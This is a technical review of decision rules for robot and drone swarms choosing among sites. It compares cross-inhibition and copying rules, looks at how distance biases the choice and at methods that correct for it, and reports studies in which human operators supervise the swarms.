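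Group size barely affected decision time under cross-inhibition, but larger groups took longer to decide under direct-switch. These simulations left out physical crowding, which would slow large groups of real robots under either rule.

Both rules become more fragile as the number of options grows. The table below shows results from the basic equations when one option has quality 1.0, the others have quality 0.92, and the non-social source favours all of them equally. The last column gives the η above which an even split can persist under cross-inhibition (type-1) when all options have quality 1.0.

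| Options | Direct-switch: support for the best, η = 0.05 | Direct-switch: support for the best, η = 0.1 | Cross-inhibition: limit on η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 66% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 67% | 51% | 0.23 |
| 5 | 57% | 37% | 0.12 |

Under an unbiased source, each extra option takes a share of the non-social updates away from the best one. In a copying group with five options and η = 0.1, the largest camp favours the best option but makes up little more than a third of the group. Zakir and colleagues likewise found that direct-switch lost much of its cohesion with three or five options, even at η below 0.1. Cross-inhibition stayed cohesive up to an η of about 0.15 and then deadlocked, at lower η when there were more options. When they also varied the bias and the qualities, direct-switch rarely reached a sizeable majority with more than three options, while cross-inhibition always united, sometimes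 on an inferior option.

The one exception was that, with a moderate η, direct-switch did slightly better with a very poor third option than with only two options. Agents that pick up the poor option from the non-social source very rarely advertise it, and the researchers suggest that these agents act much like the uncommitted agents of cross-inhibition.

### How much of the distance problem does this model contain?

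An agent is more likely to come across a near site than a far one, and the model captures this one effect of distance well through ηa. For the drone example, the horizon argument gave a ratio of 2.3 to 1 in favour of the near site. This corresponds to an ηa of about 0.3, which is one of the two values used in the physical experiments.

It leaves out travel time. Robots explored for the same time on average whichever colour they supported, and the tiles were scattered at random, so no option was further away. This omission probably matters little for copying, since unequal trips do not bias that rule, but it matters more for cross-inhibition, because longer trips to the better site raise the support that site needs to win.

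The model also leaves out the nearer site's head start. Every robot began with an opinion and the two camps began the same size, whereas a group looking for a site begins uncommitted and hears about the nearer one first. The starting point eventually stops affecting a copying group with some non-social input, but it may keep affecting a cross-inhibition group, so an even start probably makes cross-inhibition look more accurate than it would be in a real search. Together, these omissions suggest that cross-inhibition would lose more accuracy than direct-switch if somebody repeated the comparison with real distances.

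In the model, agents that already support an option keep taking opinions from the floor for the whole run, but many searchers stop looking once they have found or heard of a site. If only uncommitted agents discover options, η falls to zero in a copying group as soon as every agent has an opinion, and the better option can win again. The deadlock therefore applies to groups whose members keep discovering options for themselves. A designer may want agents to keep searching when the options can change, but would then have to accept weaker majorities under copying.

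Discovery in the tile experiments also did not depend on site quality, whereas agents in the design-pattern simulations were less likely to adopt a poor site they found, which brings ηa closer to 0.5. Changing the distances would also change η, since moving both sites further away makes all discovery rarer and moving only the better one makes discovery more biased. A fair test of distance would have to measure η and ηa for each layout.

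### Inhibition with a threshold

A 2025 study tried to improve cross-inhibition by changing how agents respond to it. In the models so far, inhibition grows in proportion to the number of rivals. *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making* instead describes agents that hardly react to inhibition until their rivals make up about a third of the group, and then react strongly. The idea comes from honeybee stop signals.

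The researchers solved the equations and simulated groups of up to 1,000 agents, but did not use robots. With qualities of 10 and 9, the non-linear response left almost no agents on the losing option and cut the decision time considerably. It also made the group less likely to choose the better option, because whichever option first reached the threshold began to suppress the other, regardless of quality. A smoother response, which rose gradually to the usual strength, gave results in between. With five options, the ordinary version stayed deadlocked, while the non-linear one eventually picked an option that had gained a lead by chance.

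The researchers combined these results into a score by multiplying the share of the group on the better option by the probability of choosing it, then dividing by the decision time. The non-linear response scored higher than the ordinary one almost everywhere, and its advantage was greatest when the options were similar. But the score gives equal weight to speed and accuracy, so halving both the decision time and the chance of a correct choice leaves it unchanged. That may be fair when the qualities are 9.5 and 10, but it is harder to defend when the worse option is much worse.

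The study did not test environmental bias, because both options were always equally easy to find. It varied how easily agents discovered them, and the non-linear response's advantage grew as discovery became easier. Under negative bias, the threshold could seriously reduce accuracy. In the drone example with short stays in the hub, the near site would reach a third of the group, about 67 drones, when the far site had only about 22. Supporters of the near site would then start to inhibit the others at full strength, while the far site's supporters would be too few to inhibit anyone. No published work on this response has tested this case, on robots or in simulation.

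## Does slower or weaker interaction reduce the pull of nearby options?

A designer who does not know where the options lie can still control how often agents influence one another. If early influence is weak, the first reports, which mostly concern near sites, spread less before reports of far sites arrive. Without measuring distance, agents can limit exchanges of opinion to long, fixed intervals, or stay silent until a set time or until they have enough evidence of their own.

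### From a group equation to a rule for one agent

The fixed interval comes from *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* (2015), which had a broader aim. Designers usually know how the whole group should behave but have to guess which individual rules will produce that behaviour. The design pattern instead derives each agent's probabilities from an equation for the group.

The equation is the honeybee model with all four of its processes. If aᵢ is the share of agents that back option i and u is the uncommitted share, then

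daᵢ/dt = γᵢu − αᵢaᵢ + ρᵢaᵢu − aᵢ · (sum of σⱼaⱼ over all rivals j).

Here γ, α, ρ and σ are the rates of discovery, abandonment, recruitment and inhibition. The designer first chooses how each rate depends on quality so that the equation settles on the best option. The designer then multiplies each rate by the time between an agent's updates to get a probability per update. In one test, agents updated every 0.2 seconds and the inhibition rate was 1 per second, so an agent that met a rival became uncommitted with probability 0.2.

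Agents don't need to know the shares aᵢ. At each update, an agent picks one other agent at random, and the chance that this partner backs option i is aᵢ. Over many agents and updates, these random meetings reproduce the recruitment and inhibition terms.

Agents can recruit and inhibit only at the hub, which would weaken those two processes relative to discovery and abandonment. The designer corrects for this by dividing the recruitment and inhibition rates by the share of agents at the hub. If a tenth of the group is there, those agents' rates must be ten times as high. The correction is the same for every option only if supporters of every option spend the same share of their time at the hub. The design pattern therefore has agents spend a fixed time away, whatever the distance to their site.

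### A fixed interval between exchanges

In the site-selection simulations, agents spent 1,000 seconds away from the hub whichever site they supported, then an average of 111 seconds at the hub, and exchanged messages only as they left it. Supporters of both sites therefore had one exchange every 1,111 seconds on average. If agents had returned to the hub straight from their site, a supporter of the near site (quality 0.7, 1.5 metres away) would have had an exchange about every 411 seconds, and a supporter of the far site (quality 1.0, 2.5 metres away) about every 611 seconds. Weighted by quality, a supporter of the near site would then have had about 4% more influence than a supporter of the far site. With the fixed absence, a supporter of the far site had 43% more influence than a supporter of the near site.

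The price is that exchanges happen 1.8 to 2.7 times less often, so recruitment and inhibition slow down by roughly that factor.

Cody and colleagues credit the 2015 study with showing that more time between interactions makes a group more resilient to negative bias. The simulations are consistent with that claim but do not test it, because they all used the same interval. The article also gives no decision times for them. It shows that a group with a long interval can choose the far site, but not how accuracy and speed change as the interval grows.

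The drone example illustrates the trade-off. Suppose drones stay at the hub for 10 seconds at a time, and a drone that returns early waits silently outside until a minimum time has passed. The table shows how strongly each supporter then advertises, according to the simple model of hub stays used earlier.

| Minimum time away | Near site (0.7, 18 s trip) | Far site (1.0, 42 s trip) | Far site's rate relative to near site's |
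|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| 30 s | 0.18 | 0.19 | 1.10 |
| 42 s | 0.13 | 0.19 | 1.43 |
| 84 s | 0.07 | 0.11 | 1.43 |

The far site overtakes the near one once the minimum reaches about 26 seconds. At 42 seconds, the length of the longest trip, travel time no longer matters, and the ratio of the two growth rates equals the ratio of the qualities. The leading camp then grows at 0.19 instead of 0.25, about a quarter slower. Raising the minimum further slows growth without changing the ratio, and doubling it to 84 seconds nearly halves both rates.

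The designer needs to know an upper limit on trip times but not the distance to any particular site. The interval in the 2015 simulations averaged twice the longer trip, which was more than this effect required, but agents drew their intervals at random and some were much shorter than 1,000 seconds. The published settings imply that about 39% of the intervals were too short for a supporter of the far site to get there and back. An agent with too short an interval still turned round halfway through it, and would have returned with its old estimate of the site's quality.

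### What a long interval leaves in place

Equal time at the hub does not stop the near site from being easier to discover. In the simulations, an uncommitted agent left the hub in a random direction, moved in a straight line, and turned back halfway through its time away if it had found nothing. Each site had a radius of 0.3 metres, so the near site lay in 6.4% of the possible directions from the hub and the far site in 3.8%. Some agents heading towards a site turned back before reaching it. After accounting for these early returns, a search trip had about a 5.0% chance of finding the near site and a 2.5% chance of finding the far one. These figures agree well with the discovery formula that the researchers fitted to their simulations.

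Longer trips reduce only the second of these handicaps. If agents stayed away for 2,000 seconds on average instead of 1,000, the near site's advantage in discovery would fall from 2.0 to about 1.85 times. However long they searched, the advantage would not fall below 1.67, the ratio of the two distances.

This explains why the groups in 2015 still chose the nearer of two equally good sites. The researchers compared a far site of quality 1.0 at 2.5 metres with alternatives of quality 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 at distances from 1.5 to 3.5 metres, running 1,000 simulations for each combination. For an alternative at 1.5 metres, distance begins to outweigh quality somewhere between qualities of 0.7 and 1.0, but the tests do not show where. They also ran the hardest case with agents that each had their own threshold for what counted as a good site, and the agents' behaviour departed furthest from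 the equations in that case.

Weaker recruitment is another way to limit early reports, and the same article contains a condition that shows when it can work. In a simpler test without distances, agents never abandoned an option and inhibited every rival equally strongly. Under those rules, consensus on the worse option b is unstable if

γₐ > γ_b + ρ_b,

where a is the better option. The group then always has a way back to the better option, because agents discover it for themselves faster than discovery and recruitment together can rebuild support for the worse one.

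The researchers set discovery to 0.6 times quality and recruitment to 0.1 times quality. With qualities of 1.0 and 0.7, the condition holds because the better option's discovery rate (0.60) is greater than the worse option's discovery and recruitment rates combined (0.42 + 0.07). In 500 runs per setting, groups of every size except ten agents chose correctly at least 90% of the time whenever the qualities differed by more than 15%.

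Distance can break this condition. If the worse option is 2.1 times as easy to find because it is closer, its discovery rate rises from 0.42 to 0.88, above 0.60. Weakening recruitment further, even to zero, cannot restore the condition. When a supporter of the near site meets a supporter of the far site, each can make the other uncommitted, and the freed agents then find the near site more often than the far one.

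### Staying silent and then signalling strongly

Reina and colleagues suggested in 2017 that agents should start with little signalling and increase it over time, to avoid both deadlock and early errors. *Improving collective decision accuracy via time-varying cross-inhibition* (Talamali, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a rule for robots and tested it in simulation.

Each robot explores from the start and commits to an option that it finds, but it recruits and inhibits with a strength h that depends on the time t since the start. In the better of two versions, called the step rule,

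h = 0 until t = τ₀ · v_max / v, and h = H_max afterwards.

Here v is the robot's estimate of its option's quality, v_max is the highest quality it can sense, and τ₀ is a waiting time the designer chooses. A robot that backs a perfect option starts signalling at τ₀, and one that backs a worse option starts later. In the other version, the ramp rule, the strength rises steadily from zero and reaches its maximum when the robot would have started signalling under the first version.

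The simulations used 200 Kilobots in an arena two metres square. One option had quality 10, and the others all had the same lower quality. The robots' estimates were noisy, and a decision required 80% of the robots to agree. Each setting had 100 runs of up to two hours.

With the inferior options at quality 9, groups that interacted weakly throughout often failed to decide within the limit, while those that interacted strongly throughout decided but were frequently wrong. *Simple individual behavioural rules for improving the collective behaviours of robot swarms* (Talamali, 2020), a thesis that covers the same experiments, reports that constant strong interaction led to the wrong option more than half the time in the mathematical model. The ramp rule did better, and the step rule did better still. In the mathematical model, the step rule was right in all 1,000 runs with three, six, nine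 and twelve options. In the robot simulations with six options, it was right in at least 93% of runs at every level of noise, as long as the inferior options had a quality of 9 or less.

With τ₀ set to 50 minutes, groups consistently decided a few minutes after that time. A clock starts the decision, so its timing does not depend on when a chance lead appears. An operator who has to plan around the decision may value this predictability more than a lower average time. However, no group can finish much before 50 minutes, even when the choice is easy.

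The quality-dependent start explains much of the gain. Suppose the 200 robots are spread evenly over six options when the silence ends, about 33 on each. Estimates are capped at 10, so about half of the best option's supporters, or about 17 robots, start signalling at 50 minutes. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16% of the robots on an option of quality 9 overestimate it enough to start as early, or about five per rival option. A typical supporter of a rival starts more than five minutes later.

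Talamali and colleagues also tried a strategy in which robots shared their estimates and each adopted the option with the highest. It was the fastest method but very inaccurate, because a single overestimate could spread through the group. When every recruited robot had to measure the option for itself, this strategy became about as accurate as cross-inhibition, except when the options were almost equal, where it could not break the tie. Some of the difference between the fastest strategy and the step rule therefore comes from fresh measurements, not the silent period. Comparing constant strong interaction with the step rule avoids this problem, since robots measured for themselves under both.

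### Would silence help a far site?

The experiments do not show whether slower or weaker interaction reduces the pull of nearby options, because the options were equally far from the centre of the arena, the robots started evenly spread across it, and there was no hub to return to. Cai and Lynch observed in 2022 that many site-selection models have the same limitation. Cody and colleagues do list changing interaction rates over time among the methods that reduce negative bias.

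In the drone example, if drones recruit from the start and stay 10 seconds at the hub, the far site has about 24% of the committed drones when half the group has committed. If they search silently first, they adopt the near and far sites in a ratio of about 5 to 3, so the far site has about 38% when they start recruiting. The silent phase removes the part of the near site's lead that comes from early recruiting, but it does not change the 5 to 3 ratio, however long it lasts.

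Under cross-inhibition, the far site needs about 33% of the committed drones to win when both camps spend equal time at the hub, but about 48% when drones return as soon as they can and stay only 10 seconds. A 38% share after silence would therefore lead to the near site if ordinary strong signalling follows and stays are short. With a fixed interval, it would lead to the far site, but the margin is small enough that chance could overturn it in a group of moderate size.

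Abandonment could correct the ratio during the silence, because agents give up poor options more often than good ones. If abandonment rates were inversely proportional to quality, the far site's share would slowly rise from 38% towards 47%. With the published settings for Talamali and colleagues' simulations, however, a robot backing an option of quality 10 would keep it for 4.7 hours on average, so only about one in six would abandon it during a 50-minute silence.

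Unlike plain silence, the step rule gives the far site's supporters a head start. They begin signalling at τ₀, while the near site's supporters wait until 1.43 times τ₀. With a τ₀ of ten minutes, the far site's drones would have more than four minutes to recruit and inhibit while their rivals stayed silent. Silent drones can still be inhibited, so the near site could lose its supporters before any of them sent a message.

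We can work this out from the cross-inhibition equations by removing all signals for the near site. Time is again in units of the average gap between messages from a supporter of a site of quality 1.0, and we ignore trips out of the hub.

| Far site's share at the end of the silence | Time to reach a majority | τ₀ needed if the near site has quality 0.7 | τ₀ needed if it has quality 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
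| 10% | 7 | 17 | 137 |
| 1% | 24 | 57 | 460 |

The rule could thus overcome a large disadvantage in discovery if the near site is clearly worse, without the drones measuring distance. When the sites are similar in quality, the wait becomes very long and the group gains little from it. The calculation assumes exact estimates. Noise would let some supporters of the near site start early, although it would also spread out the far site's starting times. Drones would also need a common starting time and a fixed value for the highest possible quality. If the best available site had quality 0.6, its supporters would stay silent for 1.67 times τ₀ even though nothing better existed.

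The researchers acknowledged that the choice of τ₀ is a weak point. Robots lose the benefit if they start to interact before any of them has found an option, and they waste time if they wait too long. According to Talamali, preliminary results indicated that the best value depends on the size of the environment, the difference between the options, the noise and how far the robots can sense. A designer usually knows few of these in advance. Talamali proposed that robots estimate the right moment themselves, but did not develop a method.

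### Collecting evidence before forming an opinion

Robots can also wait for evidence instead of for a fixed time. In *Bayesian Decentralized Decision-making for Multi-Robot Systems*, Aguirre, Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 robots that had to agree on which of two areas was safer. Dangerous events happened at random in both areas, every 20,000 time steps on average in the safer one. In the other, they happened on average every 10,000 steps in an easy task and every 15,000 in a difficult one.

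For each area, a robot kept a count of events, a, and the sum of its waiting times for them, b. The method was Bayesian, meaning that the robot started with a rough guess, here a = 2 and b = 4,000, and corrected it with each observation. It estimated the typical waiting time as b/(a + 1), so after eight events with a total wait of 160,000 steps the estimate was 164,000/11, or about 14,900 steps. That is below the true average of 20,000, but estimates for the other area were also low, so the two estimates were usually in the right order. The robot also stored its last ten waiting times and used them to calculate a 95% interval around each estimate. It formed an opinion only when the intervals for the two areas were well separated, and withdrew the opinion if they overlapped again. The more certain a robot was, the longer it advertised.

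Robots chose which area to visit next by the majority rule, but they ignored their neighbours until they had eight observations from each area. This kept a few unusual early observations from steering the whole group. The neighbours' votes could change where a robot looked, but its opinion came from its own observations.

Each setting had 64 runs. In runs that continued until all robots agreed, the groups always chose the safer area, in both tasks. This took 1.9 million steps on average in the easy task. In a faster version, robots also exchanged their values of a and b and averaged them with their own. Most of those groups had formed their opinions after about 400,000 steps and agreed soon afterwards, but some agreed on the wrong area. A robot that received a mistaken belief treated it as its own evidence and passed it on. Keeping the evidence private took more than four times as long in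 the easy task but prevented wrong decisions.

Part of that delay comes from requiring eight observations. In the easy task, a robot must wait about 160,000 steps for eight events in the safer area and 80,000 for eight in the other, excluding travel. A control group whose robots never communicated was also always right when the run continued to full agreement, but it took longer than the groups that voted.

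Aguirre and colleagues did not test unequal distances. The nest lay between the two areas, and the robots knew from the start that there were two areas and how to reach them. Requiring eight observations from each side would probably work well against the near site's head start, because a nearby area could not gain support just by being sampled sooner. But in the drone example, each drone would have to fly for eight minutes, making eight round trips to each site, before it could use anything it heard from the others. Supporters of the near site would still be at the hub more often after that, and could draw other drones to their site to sample it further. As long as opinions depended on private evidence, this would mainly slow the decision down.

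Unlike the simpler rules, the method also requires each robot to visit every option. With ten options instead of two, the same requirement would mean 80 observations per robot.

### When nobody has found the far option

All of these methods delay or weaken the effect of reports about near sites, but they can help a far site only if an agent reports it. The drones have a 500-metre range, so they would not find a perfect site at 600 metres however long they stayed silent.

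A site within range can also remain unknown, because agents that commit to the near site stop searching. Suppose that 20 robots each search until they adopt a site, and that a robot adopts the near site 20 times as often as the far one. The chance that all 20 adopt the near site is (20/21)²⁰, or about 38%. After that, waiting longer will not lead them to the far site unless some of them abandon the near one.

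Abandonment helps only if the robots stay silent for long enough. With the rates that Talamali and colleagues used, a robot backing an option of quality 7 out of 10 keeps it for about 3.3 hours on average. In a group of 20, one robot gives up the near site roughly every ten minutes, and a robot that gives it up has a 1 in 21 chance of finding the far site instead. About five robots do so during a 50-minute silence, which lowers the probability that the group misses the far site from 38% to about 30%. Adding robots would help much more. With 200 robots, the chance that none finds the far site in the first search is less than 1 in 10,000.

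## Can agents correct for distance directly?

Fixed intervals and silent periods don't require agents to measure the distance to their options. But a drone that flies to a site and back can measure the trip time and use it to offset the near site's advantages. *Discrete Consensus Decisions in Human-Collective Teams* (Cody, 2018) developed a model for robots that does this, and Cody and colleagues compared it with the original model in 2020.

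The corrected model keeps the original's rules for searching, signalling and detecting a quorum, and adds two mechanisms, interaction delay and interaction frequency modulation.

### Making supporters of near sites wait

Under interaction delay, a drone that comes back from its site has to wait in the hub before it can advertise. Meanwhile it cannot recruit or inhibit anyone, but supporters of other sites can still inhibit it. In each time step it stops waiting with probability

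qᵢ / (τ_max − τᵢ),

where qᵢ is the quality of its site, τᵢ is the round trip to that site, and τ_max is the round trip to the most distant site the group could use. The average wait is the inverse of this, (τ_max − τᵢ)/qᵢ. If the most distant usable site is 500 metres away, which is as far as the drones could explore, τ_max is 60 seconds.

| Site | Round trip | Average wait | Total before advertising |
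|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m, quality 0.7 | 18 s | 60 s | 78 s |
| 350 m, quality 1.0 | 42 s | 18 s | 60 s |
| 150 m, quality 1.0 | 18 s | 42 s | 60 s |
| 350 m, quality 0.7 | 42 s | 26 s | 68 s |

For a perfect site, the wait equals the difference between the trip time for that site and the longest trip time. Supporters of two perfect sites therefore advertise equally often, however far the sites are. Supporters of a worse site wait longer than distance alone would require, so quality now affects how often they return to advertising as well as how strongly they advertise.

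A longer wait of the same kind follows a drone's first discovery of a site. If g(d) is the probability per time step that a searching drone finds a site at distance d, the average search takes 1/g(d) steps. The drone then waits for

(1/g(d_max) − 1/g(dᵢ)) / qᵢ

steps on average, where d_max is the greatest possible distance. This is the extra time that it would have needed to find a site at the edge of the search area, again divided by quality.

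Cody and colleagues fitted g to their drones' wandering searches. If the formula measures distance in hundreds of metres, as the size of its constants suggests, the near site in the running example is 4.2 times as easy to find as the far one. The horizon argument gave only 2.3 because it assumed straight flight. After allowing for quality, drones adopt the near site about 2.9 times as often as the far one. But they wait about 2.3 times as long before advertising it, so in the first moments of a search the near site has only about 1.25 times as many active advertisers.

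### Letting supporters of far sites signal more

Interaction frequency modulation gives each site a multiplier

Mᵢ = dᵢ / d_min,

where d_min is the smallest distance at which a site can lie. Supporters of site i recruit an uncommitted drone with probability Mᵢqᵢ·Nᵢ/N, where Nᵢ is the number of supporters and N is the size of the group. A supporter of site i becomes uncommitted with a probability equal to the sum of Mⱼqⱼ·Nⱼ/N over all rival sites j.

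With d_min at 150 metres, the multiplier is 1 for the near site and 2.33 for the far site. A supporter of the near site then signals with strength 0.7 and a supporter of the far site with strength 2.33, which is 3.3 times as strong. Without the multiplier, the ratio would be 1.4. The formula gives a value above 1 when more than 43% of the group backs the far site, so these "probabilities" are better read as relative rates.

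The drones also applied this multiplier to the messages they use to detect a quorum, which makes an early lead less likely to produce one. In the earlier example, with 75 drones backing the near site and 24 backing the far one, the multiplier cuts the near site's share of messages from about 80% to about 64%, and the chance of 15 in a row for that site from about 4% to about 0.1%.

Cody and colleagues tested the two mechanisms only together. Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, credit the delay with the gain in accuracy and the frequency modulation with faster decisions. That makes sense, since the delay holds every supporter back while a frequency multiplier of 1 or more never does. But their experiment also used only the complete model, so it does not show how much each mechanism contributes.

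### The simulations without operators

The running example comes from simulations of four groups of 200 drones in an area of about two square kilometres, with four sites around each hub. The hubs formed a square with sides of 600 metres, so the groups' search areas overlapped. After a group moved, it searched again from its new hub, and the difficulty of its next decision depended on which sites remained nearby.

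Cody and colleagues generated 28 trials of twelve decisions, ran each trial ten times with each model, and averaged the results.

| Decisions | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, corrected | Time, original | Time, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult (best site farthest) | 6.8% | 64.0% | 3.2 min | 5.8 min |
| Easy (best site nearest) | 70.5% | 76.7% | 2.2 min | 4.2 min |
| All | 52.1% | 74.6% | 2.5 min | 4.8 min |

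The abstract and the journal version, *Human-Collective Collaborative Target Selection* (2021), both describe the corrected model as 57% more accurate on difficult decisions. The gain is actually 57 percentage points, and the corrected groups were right more than nine times as often as the original ones.

They were also much slower, taking about 80% longer on difficult decisions and about 90% longer on easy ones. For difficult decisions the extra time, about two and a half minutes, looks reasonable. If the best site has quality 1.0 and the others 0.7 to 0.9, each wrong choice loses between 0.1 and 0.3 of quality, so a gain of 57 percentage points in accuracy raises the average quality of the chosen site by roughly 0.06 to 0.17.

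Cody and colleagues found that the correction, which took an extra two minutes, significantly improved accuracy overall and on difficult decisions. They reported no significant gain on easy decisions, where the average rose by six points but the median fell from 87.5% to 83.3%. A group cannot tell which kind of decision it faces, so it has to spend the extra time on every one.

In difficult decisions, the original model was more often right when it took longer (a correlation of 0.44), as expected from the trade-off between speed and accuracy. In easy decisions, slower runs of both models were more often wrong, probably because another site had gained early support and the group took time to resolve the contest.

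### Other distances and group sizes

Leaf and Adams (2022), in *Measuring Resilience in Collective Robotic Algorithms*, simulated both models again, with groups of 100, 300 and 500 agents. They placed four sites 250 to 400 metres from the hub, with qualities of 60, 70, 80 and 90 out of 100. They ran each setting fifty times and counted a group as wrong if it had not agreed after 100,000 iterations. The ranges below cover the three group sizes.

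| Position of the best site | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 90–100% | 72–100% |
| Second nearest | 60–94% | 62–90% |
| Farthest | 0–8% | 52–88% |

The original model failed here although the farthest site was only 1.6 times as far away as the nearest. The nearest site had a quality of 80 and the best site 90, a gap too small to make up for the difference in travel time when stays in the hub are short. The correction fixed most of these decisions. When the best site was also the nearest, however, distance already favoured it, and the correction lowered the worst result from 90% to 72%.

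The main purpose of the study was to see what happens when a group loses members partway through a decision. Leaf and Adams removed a quarter or half of the agents at different stages, and accuracy changed little, because the removals left the share of agents behind each site roughly as it was. The results from these runs also show the effect of group size:

| Best site | Model | Started with 100 agents | Started with 500 agents |
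|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | Original | 82% | 98–100% |
| Nearest | Corrected | 68% | 94–96% |
| Farthest | Original | 12% | 0% |
| Farthest | Corrected | 58% | 80–86% |

Only the original model with the best site farthest away became less accurate as the group grew, because groups there tend on average towards the wrong site. The correction reverses this tendency, so adding agents then helps. In the easy layout, the correction reduces accuracy mostly in small groups, which suggests that the corrected model still favours a near site that is best, but weakly enough for chance to overcome the preference when there are few agents. Leaf and Adams did not report decision times.

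### Does weighting by distance overcorrect?

The multiplier M depends only on distance, but a far site's disadvantage also depends on how long drones stay in the hub. The following figures illustrate this and are calculated from the hub-time model, not taken from simulations. In that model, the advertising rate for site i is qᵢ·T/(T + tᵢ), where T is the length of a hub stay and tᵢ is the round-trip time. Frequency modulation multiplies this rate by Mᵢ.

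If T is very short, the rate is close to qᵢ·T/tᵢ. Since tᵢ is proportional to distance, the multiplier exactly cancels the effect of distance. If T is very long, trip time hardly affects the rate, so the multiplier makes every supporter of the far site count 2.33 times.

The table compares the mistakes that occur in each version while sites compete for uncommitted drones. The middle column is for the version without the multiplier, and gives the quality above which a site at 150 metres wrongly gets ahead of a perfect site at 350 metres. The last column is for the version with the multiplier, and gives the quality above which a site at 350 metres wrongly gets ahead of a perfect site at 150 metres.

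| Stay in the hub | No multiplier: near site wrongly ahead above | Multiplier: far site wrongly ahead above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 10 s | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| 20 s | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 60 s | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Very long | Never | 0.43 |

When drones stay for more than about 20 seconds, a far site of quality 0.7 gains recruits faster than a perfect site nearby. From about 27 seconds, errors are worse with the multiplier than without it. The multiplier also pulls the group towards the farther of two equally good sites, by 26% for a 10-second stay and 78% for a 60-second stay. Most designers would want the opposite, since the nearer site means a shorter move.

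Stays in the original model averaged a little over 3 seconds. If the corrected drones stayed that long too, frequency modulation alone would have corrected recruitment almost exactly. But the interaction delay already compensated for travel time. With both mechanisms in place, and assuming a stay of 3 seconds and a τ_max of 60 seconds, a supporter of the far site at quality 0.7 advertises nearly one and a half times as much as a supporter of a perfect near site. The correction should therefore have made the easy decisions much less accurate, yet in 2020 their average accuracy rose slightly.

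The likely explanation is that neither mechanism changes how many drones find each site, and the near site's lead in discovery offsets the overcorrection. The next table compares the far site's share of the drones that find a site for themselves with the share of committed drones it needs to win under cross-inhibition. The comparison assumes two sites and uses the fitted discovery curve.

| Layout | Far site's share from discovery | Share needed, original | Share needed, multiplier only | Share needed, multiplier and delay |
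|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0.7, far 1.0 | 26% | 51% | 16% | 2% |
| Near 1.0, far 0.7 | 14% | 81% | 44% | 21% |

In the difficult layout, the original model needs far more support for the best site than discovery provides, and the corrected model needs less. In the easy layout, the near site still wins under the full correction, but its margin shrinks from 67 points to 7. Recruitment would narrow the margin further before every drone has an opinion, because each supporter of the far site now signals more. This fits the simulations of Leaf and Adams, where small groups lost accuracy in the easy layout and large groups mostly kept it. Real groups chose among four sites, so the table can explain the direction of the results but not their size.

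It also shows that the multiplier has a stronger effect in a contest between two camps than in the race for uncommitted drones. Under cross-inhibition, the multiplier strengthens both recruitment and inhibition, so it affects the balance point twice, whereas travel time affects it only once. To cancel travel time exactly during recruitment, a drone would have to weight its messages in proportion to its whole cycle, T + tᵢ. At the balance point, the weight would have to be proportional to the square root of T + tᵢ, so no single multiplier can cancel travel time in both cases. Having drones stay away from the hub for a fixed interval avoids this problem but slows the decision, as described earlier.

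### Adding a human operator

Cody and colleagues also gave the groups a supervisor. Twenty-eight people, mostly students and graduates from around Vanderbilt University, each oversaw four groups at once. A map showed them every site that the drones had discovered, with its estimated quality and its current support. They could make three kinds of request, which only drones in the hub received:

- *Investigate* made ten uncommitted drones adopt a chosen site.
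- *Abandon* made a site's supporters in the hub uncommitted.
- *Decide* committed two drones to a site, and these then committed the others. It worked only once 30% of the group backed the site.

Each operator completed three twenty-minute trials. Besides the original and corrected models, the study tested a human-driven version in which the drones searched for sites but did not recruit or inhibit one another, so the operator had to build support and make the choice. The last column of the table gives the number of interventions per operator over twelve decisions. An intervention is a request to abandon a site that already had at least 10% support.

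| Version with operator | Accuracy, difficult | Accuracy, easy | Time, difficult | Time, easy | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | 95.3% | 4.2 min | 2.1 min | 4.8 |
| Corrected | 81.4% | 94.4% | 4.7 min | 3.4 min | 2.2 |
| Human-driven | 88.5% | 95.9% | 6.2 min | 4.7 min | 5.0 |

Supervision by a human operator raised the original model's accuracy on difficult decisions from 7% to 56%, but decisions took a minute longer. The corrected groups were more accurate than that without an operator, though they took a minute and a half longer. Adding an operator raised their accuracy by another 17 points on difficult decisions and 18 on easy ones, and made them about a minute faster.

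Improving both speed and accuracy is unusual in this literature. It was possible here because the operator, unlike any drone, can compare all the sites on the map and end a discussion as soon as the best one has enough support. A supervised group is therefore not making a leaderless decision, and its results provide little evidence about what simple agents can do alone.

In the human-driven version, operators chose the best site in 88% of difficult decisions, which they could do only if the drones had found it. The drones therefore seldom failed to find the best site, at least when the group had six minutes. Unsupervised groups that corrected for distance were right 64% of the time. Most of the difference probably comes from how the drones settled on a site, so better decision rules might improve accuracy without changing how the drones search.

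The human-driven version was not significantly more accurate than the corrected one, and operators always did it last, after two trials of practice. It was also slower and needed about twice as many requests per minute.

Cody and colleagues conclude that the corrected model needs less operator influence. Interventions did fall by more than half, but requests in general became more frequent, rising from 0.57 per minute for each decision with the original model to 0.66 with the corrected one, and the decisions lasted longer. The requests mattered less, however. On difficult decisions, the original model did better the more requests it received (a correlation of 0.58), while the corrected model did about equally well however many it received.

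The corrected model depended less on the operator than the original did, but people reported similar workloads with both. They reported lower mental demand and time pressure when they made every decision themselves. The researchers suggest that an operator who shares a decision has to keep track of what the group is doing and act before it decides. Practice may also explain part of the difference, since the human-driven trial always came last. Operators predicted what a group would do next more accurately with the corrected model (90% correct) than with the original (79%) or the human-driven version (77%).

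Roundtree and colleagues extended the experiment to 56 people by adding 28 operators who used a different display. It showed all 800 drones individually, where the earlier one had summarised each group in a single box. These operators used only the corrected and human-driven versions. The researchers recorded the average quality of the chosen sites, on a scale to 100:

| Difficult decisions | Display of individual drones | Summary display |
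|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 90.4 | 92.0 |
| Human-driven | 88.4 | 92.9 |

The display made a significant difference only in the human-driven version, so the correction seems to protect the outcome from a poor display as well as an inattentive operator. However, the two groups of operators came from different universities and may have differed in more than the display they used.

With the summary display, the human-driven version was seven points more accurate on difficult decisions, but its choices were on average less than one point better on the 100-point scale. It also took more than a minute and a half longer.

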